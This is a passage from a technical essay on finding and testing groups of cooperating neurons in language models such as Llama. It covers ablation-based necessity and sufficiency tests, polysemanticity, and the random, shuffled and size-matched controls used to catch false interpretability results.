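For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then link pairs that score highly on the same prompts more often than expected by chance. Suppose one neuron is in the top five on 10,000 of ten million prompts and another on 20,000. If the two are unrelated, they should share about 20 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The researchers require a z-score of at least 8, so this pair would need to share at least 56 prompts to be linked. They also require at least five shared prompts, to avoid linking neurons that rarely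 reach the top five and coincide only once or twice.

The Leiden community detection algorithm then divides the graph into densely linked groups. Its resolution setting controls group size, and the team pools the results from six resolutions. A neuron can belong to only one group at each resolution, but it may belong to different groups at different resolutions. The team removes the 17 "always on" neurons and keeps groups of up to 128 neurons.

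A link shows only that two neurons tend to matter on the same prompts, so the groups still need a causal test.

### Three tests on new prompts

The researchers tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They set activations to zero at the last token only, in some or all of the layers a group spans, and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
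|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Group sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model is certain of one word, a divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

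The layer test excludes groups that only cancel out other neurons in the same layers. Such a group would pass the other two tests, because removing it would do damage and keeping only that group would not. It would fail the layer test because removing all the neurons in those layers would also do no damage.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero may not be a neutral way to remove it, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, but using an average activation instead may make little difference in Llama. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the 1% of units most relevant to various grammatical tasks. The accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama and four other models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero.

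### How many predictions the groups explain

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. This fell to 8.7% when the same group had to pass across at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons covered about 6.7% of prompts. This is a partial explanation because it covers only what the MLP neurons in those layers contribute at the last token.

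The team had a language model classify 5,281 of the groups by function. It assigned 42.3% to common phrases, such as "each other", and 19.5% to suppressing a particular word. Grammar groups made up only 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups covered. Retrieval and computation groups made up 3.7% of the total and accounted for 2.9% of those prompts. These labels are approximate, but the small share for retrieval is consistent with earlier evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

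Small groups are also unlikely to account for a whole prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied in a Qwen model. This raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token to stay within 2.9%, and the largest needed about 286,000.

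Each prompt also had many chances to count as explained. The researchers had thousands of groups, and for each one they tried every unbroken run in its list of layers, which gives 21 possibilities for a group in six layers. Some prompts would count as explained by luck, so the coverage figure needs a shuffled control.

### Influence, activity and shuffled groups

In a separate experiment, the team built groups from one million prompts and tested them on 852,263 others. They changed how they chose the top five neurons in each layer but kept the same causal tests.

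| Basis for choosing neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Standardized activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups from the main method | 2.91% |

Groups of highly active neurons explained about a quarter as many prompts as groups of influential ones. A neuron can be very active while adding a vector that has little effect on the prediction, so activity alone is a poor guide to importance. The main method also had a built-in advantage on the necessity test, because its score estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, and the test sets neurons to zero.

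Grouping by activity may still be better than chance, because the shuffled groups were not a random sample of Llama's neurons. To make them, the researchers took groups from the main method that had explained at least one prompt and exchanged members between them within each layer. Every shuffled group therefore had the same size and layers as a successful group and consisted of neurons already known to be influential. One of those neurons might pass the tests in a single layer by itself. Groups drawn at random from all of Llama's neurons would probably do much worse, and activity-based groups might easily beat them.

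The result also provides little evidence about the methods neuroscientists use. PCA-ICA also uses moments of moderate activity, whereas here a neuron counted only if it was among the five most active in its layer at one token. A closer comparison would correlate Llama's neurons over many tokens, as Deng and colleagues did with sparse autoencoder features, and run the same three tests on the resulting groups.

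### Removing and keeping the "an" group

The six neurons that favor words starting with a vowel after "an" are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without regard to whether the group had passed its tests on them. The intact model's top word had an average probability of 0.57.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
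|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Keeping ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers preserved most predictions. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most likely next word was "essential", with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, it was "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article "an".

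Removing the six neurons did slightly more damage than removing almost all the neurons in their layers. This may be because, when only the six are removed, the other neurons still promote words that suit the topic, such as "crucial", and nothing limits them to words that start with a vowel.

Six random neurons are a weak control because most neurons contribute little at any given token. A better control would be six neurons from the same layers with similar scores on these prompts.

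### Keeping some of the members

To see how the group's six members work together, the researchers tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed its tests. Each time, they kept the subset and the always-on neurons and set every other MLP neuron in the six layers to zero. Each layer has one member, so the layer number identifies it.

| Members kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
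|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it barely reduces that effect. The group's neurons are therefore redundant, though some contribute far more than others.

Redundancy of this kind can arise even if the neurons in a group don't affect each other. Suppose that without the group, the odds that the next word starts with a vowel are 1 to 100. One neuron multiplies the odds by 100, and two others multiply them by 50 each. The strong neuron alone brings the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The two weaker ones together bring them to 25 to 1, or 96%, and all three bring them to 2,500 to 1, or 99.96%. Removing only the strong neuron therefore lowers the probability by less than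 four percentage points.

The layer-5 and layer-12 neurons together did at least as well as the layer-12 and layer-14 neurons. This is unexpected if the layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself, because it should then add more to the layer-12 neuron than the layer-5 neuron does. The layer-5 neuron may increase the activation of the layer-12 neuron. Or the layer-14 neuron may fail badly on a few prompts, which would raise its average divergence even if it usually works better.

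The team repeated the subset experiment on three other groups, and one of them was far less redundant. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Removing just one neuron, in layer 23, raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron may produce most of the group's effect directly, or the later neurons may depend on it, since it is in the group's earliest layer.

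### Redundant votes or backups?

When removing one neuron does little damage, another part of the model may have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), removing an attention head changed the direct effect of roughly 40% of the neurons in the final MLP layer.

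Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. Three attention heads normally help it choose "Mary" over "John". Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 in log odds, because eight backup heads took over. When the team removed the three heads and kept the outputs of the identified backups at their original values, the preference fell sharply. The backups must therefore have changed their outputs in response to the removal.

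In the "an" group, removing the layer-14 neuron cannot change the other members' activations, because they are all in earlier layers. They can offset its loss only through contributions they were already making, although the layers after 14 could still compensate. Removing the layer-5 neuron can change the activations of the four members in later layers. Researchers could remove it while freezing those four at their original activations. If this did more damage than removing the neuron without freezing them, the four had been compensating for its loss.

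Backups also make groups harder to find. Gong and colleagues found that the best standard score calculated on the intact model ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 67% of the time. Their own score, which measures how much more a head matters once the three main heads are removed, did so 94% of the time. Shilov and colleagues score neurons only in the intact model, so their groups could lack neurons that become important only when others fail.

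### Keeping a part and cueing with a part

In the subset experiment, part of the group could perform the whole group's function. The experiment did not test pattern completion, in which some members activate the rest, because the researchers held the missing members at zero.

| | Partial retention | Partial cueing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One on which the group normally matters | One on which it normally does not |
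| Chosen members | Compute their own activations | The researcher sets their activations |
| Other members | Held at zero | Free to respond |
| Measurement | The model's prediction | The other members' activations |

In the six-unit Hopfield network, partial retention would mean deleting some units and checking whether an outside program could still recognize the pattern from the rest. The closest neuroscience result comes from sleeping rats, in which reader neurons responded almost fully to an incomplete assembly.

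Another study of neurons comes close to partial cueing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a chat version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons in six clusters, with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each cluster's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six clusters, this changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

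Multiplying activations cannot switch on an inactive group, because a neuron with an activation of 0.02 reaches only 0.08 when multiplied by 4. The researchers judged these interventions by the model's answers rather than by the activity of other clusters. They did estimate one neuron's influence on another by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's activation. Such estimates could show where recruitment is likely, but they are specific to a text on which the neurons are already active.

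In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models by adding neurons' output vectors to the running state, which worked about as well as trained steering methods. Adding a neuron's vector affects later layers in the same way as activating the neuron, so the technique would suit a cueing experiment. But their aim was to change the model's behavior, which can happen whether or not the rest of a group becomes active.

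For the "an" group, the one-way completion test described earlier would have four steps:

1. Record the average activations of the members in layers 2, 5 and 8 on prompts ending in "an".
2. Choose a neutral prompt, such as one ending in "the", and set those three neurons to the recorded values at its last token.
3. Let the rest of the model run normally, and measure how much the members in layers 12, 13 and 14 change.
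4. Repeat this with three neurons from outside the group, in the same layers and with equally large effects on the running state.

If the later members respond much more to the early members than to the substitutes, the group works at least partly as a chain. If they don't, each member probably detects "an" from the text and contributes separately to the output. The group would then still be necessary and sufficient in its layers, but activating some of its members would not activate the rest.

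The 64-subset experiment could give a preliminary answer without new interventions. The kept members computed their own activations, so recording the layer-12 neuron with and without the layer-5 neuron would show whether the layer-5 neuron drives it. That might also explain why the two work so well as a pair.

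## Are individual neurons the right members of a group?

The tests on Llama treated individual MLP neurons as the possible members of a group. For years, many interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong units, because one neuron can be active on several unrelated inputs. Work from 2026 suggests this problem is smaller than it seemed, at least for MLP neurons. But a neuron can still belong to several groups, and a list of members can leave out how strongly each one is active.

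### Why many researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed even harder to understand. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

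The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, or fixed ratio of activations, instead of its own neuron. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. A later neuron measures a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes the two negative ones. If the first two concepts are present together, their readings fall to 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together.

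Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models an unproven hypothesis.

### What directions would mean for the tests

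Assembly tests have trouble with concepts represented as directions, even when there are as many neurons as concepts. Suppose two neurons represent concept A by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and concept B by (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other, but each neuron helps represent both.

| What the researcher removes | Reading for A when only A is present | Reading for B when only B is present |
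|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Both neurons | 0 | 0 |
| Direction A | 0 | 1 |

To remove direction A, the researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it. Only this intervention affects A alone, and no choice of neurons to remove has the same effect. Removing neuron 1 when only A is present creates a false reading of −0.48 for B.

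The pair would pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency both on texts where A matters and on texts about B. But if B were rare in the test prompts, the pair would look specific to A. A large effect from ablation therefore doesn't prove that a set of neurons is the right description of what the network computes.

The neuroscientists' methods partly avoid this problem. The weights from PCA-ICA define a direction, which becomes a list of members only when researchers apply a cutoff. In the example, a cutoff based on the size of the weights would give A and B the same two members.

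The problem is worse when a model's neurons line up poorly with the concepts it uses. In an MLP there is reason to expect some alignment, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Mixing the neurons' activations before that step would change the calculation, so the neurons are not an arbitrary choice of units.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit influenced this preference. They kept the most influential units, set the rest to their average activations and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Their measure of success was

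faithfulness = (*m*circuit − *m*none) / (*m*model − *m*none)

Here *m* is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured in log odds, and "none" means every unit is set to its average. If the preference is 6 for the intact model, 5.5 for the circuit and 1 with every unit at its average, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also set only the circuit's units to their averages, to check that the preference disappeared.

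About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons favored the features partly because, instead of the neurons' own activations, they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which is a sum of the neurons' vectors. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger than those built from the activations.

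This shows that a few neurons can control a behavior, but not that each has a single function. The task was also narrow. The sentences in each set were similar, so the average activations already contained much of what the model needed, and the circuit only had to supply the difference between singular and plural.

However, single neurons could matter a lot. In the state capitals experiment, the team examined one neuron whose automatic description was the word "is" in references to state capitals. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

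### Does each neuron have one job?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.

These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how the auditor treats weak activations and what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one broad job or several. Counting poles also makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each. This makes no difference for ablation at a single token, where a neuron has only one sign. But a method that groups neurons across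 many prompts could mix the two jobs, and the scores used to find the neuron communities in Llama do not separate them.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons whose role gradually expands to related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also says that, in a famous InceptionV1 circuit, no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that seemed to hold hidden information about cars for later neurons to recover. If so, this group would not be an assembly under Buzsáki's definition, because it has no reader.

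Other researchers were skeptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings are understood.

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in three ways:

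- **Detection.** A model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. A neuron for basketball is easy to tell from random text even if its description says only "sport".
- **Simulation.** The model also predicted the neuron's activation token by token. For strong activations, these predictions were good enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
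- **Writing.** Guided by the description, a model wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. The results also apply best to strong activations, where neurons have most of their effect.

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output, which is to make "John" more likely. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs did not mention this job.

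They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another, so this result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one job. Other researchers at Anthropic still describe neurons as polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context.

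Researchers who group neurons should therefore look at both their inputs and their outputs. Two neurons that respond to different texts may promote the same output word, and a method based only on co-activation would miss this similarity.

### Facts spread over related neurons

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The model recalled facts through several interpretable paths.

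A distributed group of neurons need not be an arbitrary collection. Suppose a model uses neurons for Paris, French landmarks and museums to recall that the Louvre is in Paris. Removing only the museum neurons may do little damage because the other neurons still lead to "Paris". A small group can therefore fail the necessity test even though its members contribute to the answer.

Such a group may also be hard to separate from groups for related facts. Removing the Paris neurons might damage the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower as well. A researcher who compared questions about the Louvre only with arithmetic would think the group was specific to one fact. Comparing them with questions about other museums and other places in Paris would better show whether the group stores that particular fact or supplies information that many facts share.

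Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This makes groups that span layers more plausible. If the same vector means much the same thing in layers 5 and 12, neurons in those layers can support the same prediction by adding similar vectors, even if they don't affect each other.

### The running state is more crowded

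Even if neurons are good units within an MLP, concepts may still overlap in the running state, to which the neurons add their outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons each add a vector to a state of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 vectors can be at right angles to one another, so many of the neurons' vectors must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running state but not in the neurons, partly because the running state needs compression much more and partly because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference.

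In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied 12 language models and found that the coordinates of the running state are not completely arbitrary either. They gave the models 627 sentences and matched each coordinate in one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate in another. On sentences they had not used for matching, the average correlation between matched pairs was 0.27. It fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's coordinates, which mixes the coordinates together but preserves all distances between sentences.

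The difference was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did much better than the original coordinates, so most of the shared structure still lies along directions that combine several coordinates. Researchers could apply the same kind of control to MLP neurons by randomly rotating the activations within a layer and searching for groups among the rotated coordinates. If groups of real neurons passed the causal tests much more often than groups of rotated coordinates, that would be evidence that neurons are better members than arbitrary directions.

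Overlap in the running state also makes connections a poor guide to group membership. Turner and colleagues explain that two components can have a strong connection even if they never interact on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, researchers found that many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the connected features were never active together. Co-activation can therefore rule out connections that have no effect in practice.

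### Larger models and unusual texts

The November 2026 study of 23 models by inneratom-ai measured how many neurons models of different sizes need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The number needed also rose with model size in the three other families of ordinary models.

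| Family | Range of model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, because those circuits only had to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, while here the model had to preserve its predictions in general. The numbers are also compatible with each neuron having one function, since a larger model could use more neurons with narrower functions. Given these numbers, though, a group of ten neurons is likely to be a smaller part of what a larger model does on each token.

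The study also raises a problem with the model that Tigges and colleagues used, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to only a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. In two other models of this type, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may matter less in the model from Goodfire's study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked.

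A different objection is that the results may depend on which texts are used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts, system prompts and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post has no experiments, but the concern is reasonable because rare functions are easy to miss. If a neuron's second function comes up once in every million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A neuron group could also look specific to one function because the sample contained no examples of its others.

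### Members of several groups

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. Many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques have mixed selectivity, which means they respond to several features of a task at once, and their responses change with context. de Varda and colleagues call this the biological counterpart of polysemanticity. Neuroscientists still accept neurons as members of assemblies. The retinal cells that Herzog and colleagues studied each belonged to 2.7 groups on average, and in Buzsáki's account the same neuron can take part in different assemblies for different readers.

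The comparison works because the other neurons active with it can determine what a neuron's activity means. A cortical neuron sends its spikes to the same targets whichever assembly is active, and an MLP neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. In both cases, the combined effect depends on which other neurons are active and how strongly. A polysemantic neuron can therefore be a useful member of a group, as long as the method allows it to belong to more than one. The modules that Yu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 could not overlap, because their algorithm assigned every neuron to exactly one module.

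Researchers could test overlapping groups by removing the shared and unshared neurons separately. In the earlier example, two groups of 30 neurons had ten in common. If removing the 20 neurons found only in the first group disrupts that group's function but not the second's, the groups are at least partly separate.

When two groups have the same members, as A and B did in the two-neuron example, removing those neurons cannot distinguish the groups. Researchers would have to change the pattern of activity instead. On a text about A, they could set the two neurons to the values they normally have for B. If the model then behaved as if the text were about B, the function would depend on the neurons' relative activations, and a list of members would not fully describe the group.

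## When do the tests give the wrong answer?

Nobody has a correct list of the groups in a brain or a language model, so it is hard to notice when a test gets them wrong. Mistakes are easier to notice in a system that people designed, in data with planted structure, or in a network that has not learned anything. Researchers have tried analysis methods on all three. Some gave convincing results when there was little to find, and others missed parts that had a real function.

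### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors (electronic switches), and engineers know what every part of it does. They had the simulated chip start up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviors.

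Disabling one transistor at a time had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Some of the others each stopped only one game when disabled, so a researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game.

Three games are too few to tell a general part from a specialized one. Suppose a random half of all programs use a circuit. The chance that exactly one of three games uses it is 3 × 0.5³, or 37.5%. With ten games, the chance that exactly one uses it is about 1%.

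The analyses of activity also gave plausible results. The researchers treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. A few transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five they show is directly involved in setting that brightness. Most pairs among 64 transistors were weakly correlated, but the number that switched on together differed greatly from the number in shuffled data. The transistors were therefore coordinated, but this coordination did not reveal the chip's registers or arithmetic unit.

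Jonas and Kording also used a method related to PCA to reduce the whole chip's activity to six components. Some components followed the clock signal that synchronizes the chip, a clear case of shared input. Another followed the signal for reading and writing memory. They got better results with a method that tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

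The study shows that these methods can mislead, but not how often they do so in brains, which differ from chips in many ways. The researchers also disabled only single transistors, not the sets that their activity analysis had picked out, so they did not test whether co-activation and lesions together would have found the real circuits.

### Convincing results from untrained networks

An untrained network has the same structure as a trained one but has learned no function. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on copies with random weights that matched the trained weights' mean and variance. A separate language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used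 each description to judge which tokens had activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token occurred. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower.

A random network can score well because it still responds to the same word in a similar way each time. A feature active on a single word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they did not.

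The same error can occur with neuron groups. If two random neurons both happen to have large weights for the word "bank", they will be active together whenever it appears, including in new texts. The pair would pass tests of co-activation and recurrence even though training did not link the two neurons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. Repeating the tests on new data would expose the error. If a researcher tests 1,000 meaningless neuron groups at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by luck, but only two or three of those will pass again on new data.

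Fresh data cannot expose structure that a random network really has, because that structure will return. The paper therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on *B* randomized copies of the network and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, *p* is 1/21 (about 0.048) if no copy matches the real network and 2/21 (about 0.095) if one does.

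The paper's experiments show how much this control can change a result. Simple classifiers that used BERT's activations to tell whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random copies of BERT. Other results did pass the control. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and for the locations of places on a map, the last layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat them.

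Researchers can also permute the trained weights instead of drawing new ones, which keeps the exact size of every weight. Size seems to matter, because in Heap and colleagues' larger models, copies with matched weights resembled the trained network more than the network with its starting weights did. But scrambling weights can silence many neurons, as it did in the spiking network, so a fair comparison should include only neurons about equally active in both networks.

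Both controls suit co-activation tests better than ablation tests. A random network's predictions are meaningless, so the damage ablation does to them is a poor baseline for judging the damage it does to a trained model's predictions.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right units in data where those units are known. They made each data point, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, giving each the correct number of directions and the correct number active at a time.

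When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real models, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were common ones. A method for finding neuron groups could likewise account for most of the activity while missing every rare group.

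The team then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Deng and colleagues found their components. In some versions, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These versions did about as well as ordinary autoencoders on the quality of their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which involves changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

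This control was only partly random. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so the learned part of a direction could be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The autoencoder could also learn when each feature should be active. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for random directions, probably because the editing method searches tens of thousands of features for useful ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a group is special unless the same search does worse on random groups.

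### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Removing a group changes the numbers that later layers receive, and some points in a network may be fragile to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in a family of image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 images. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates of this change before applying it. If the real change is (3, −1, 0), for example, a shuffled version is (0, 3, −1). Both have a length of √10 and are applied at the same place in the network, but the shuffled one is no longer related to what the block computed.

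In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The average difference between the real and shuffled changes was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a transformer for images, some real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled versions. The method can therefore detect a block's specific contribution when that contribution is large. The two models differ partly because removing one MambaVision block does so little damage.

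To use this control on a neuron group, researchers would calculate how removing the group changes the running state, shuffle the coordinates of that change and apply the shuffled change. But some coordinates are normally much larger than others, so shuffling can put a big change where the model usually has small values. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, which keeps the size of each one the same.

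Another group of real neurons is a more natural comparison. It should match the original in size, layers, typical activity and output norm, which is the length of the vector that the group adds to the state. The shuffled groups in the Llama study matched only in size and layers. Gong and colleagues matched attention heads in GPT-2 more carefully, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the three main heads in depth, the damage caused by removing them and how far their removal shifted the output. Their method ranked a true backup head above another head 94% of the time after they removed the main heads, but only 40% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, after they removed a matched set, so the backups were tied to those three main heads in particular.

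### Activations that never occur naturally

Driving a group can change the output through a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has four inputs and three hidden units, and it assigns an input to class A if the hidden units' activations sum to a positive number.

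| Input to the hidden units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
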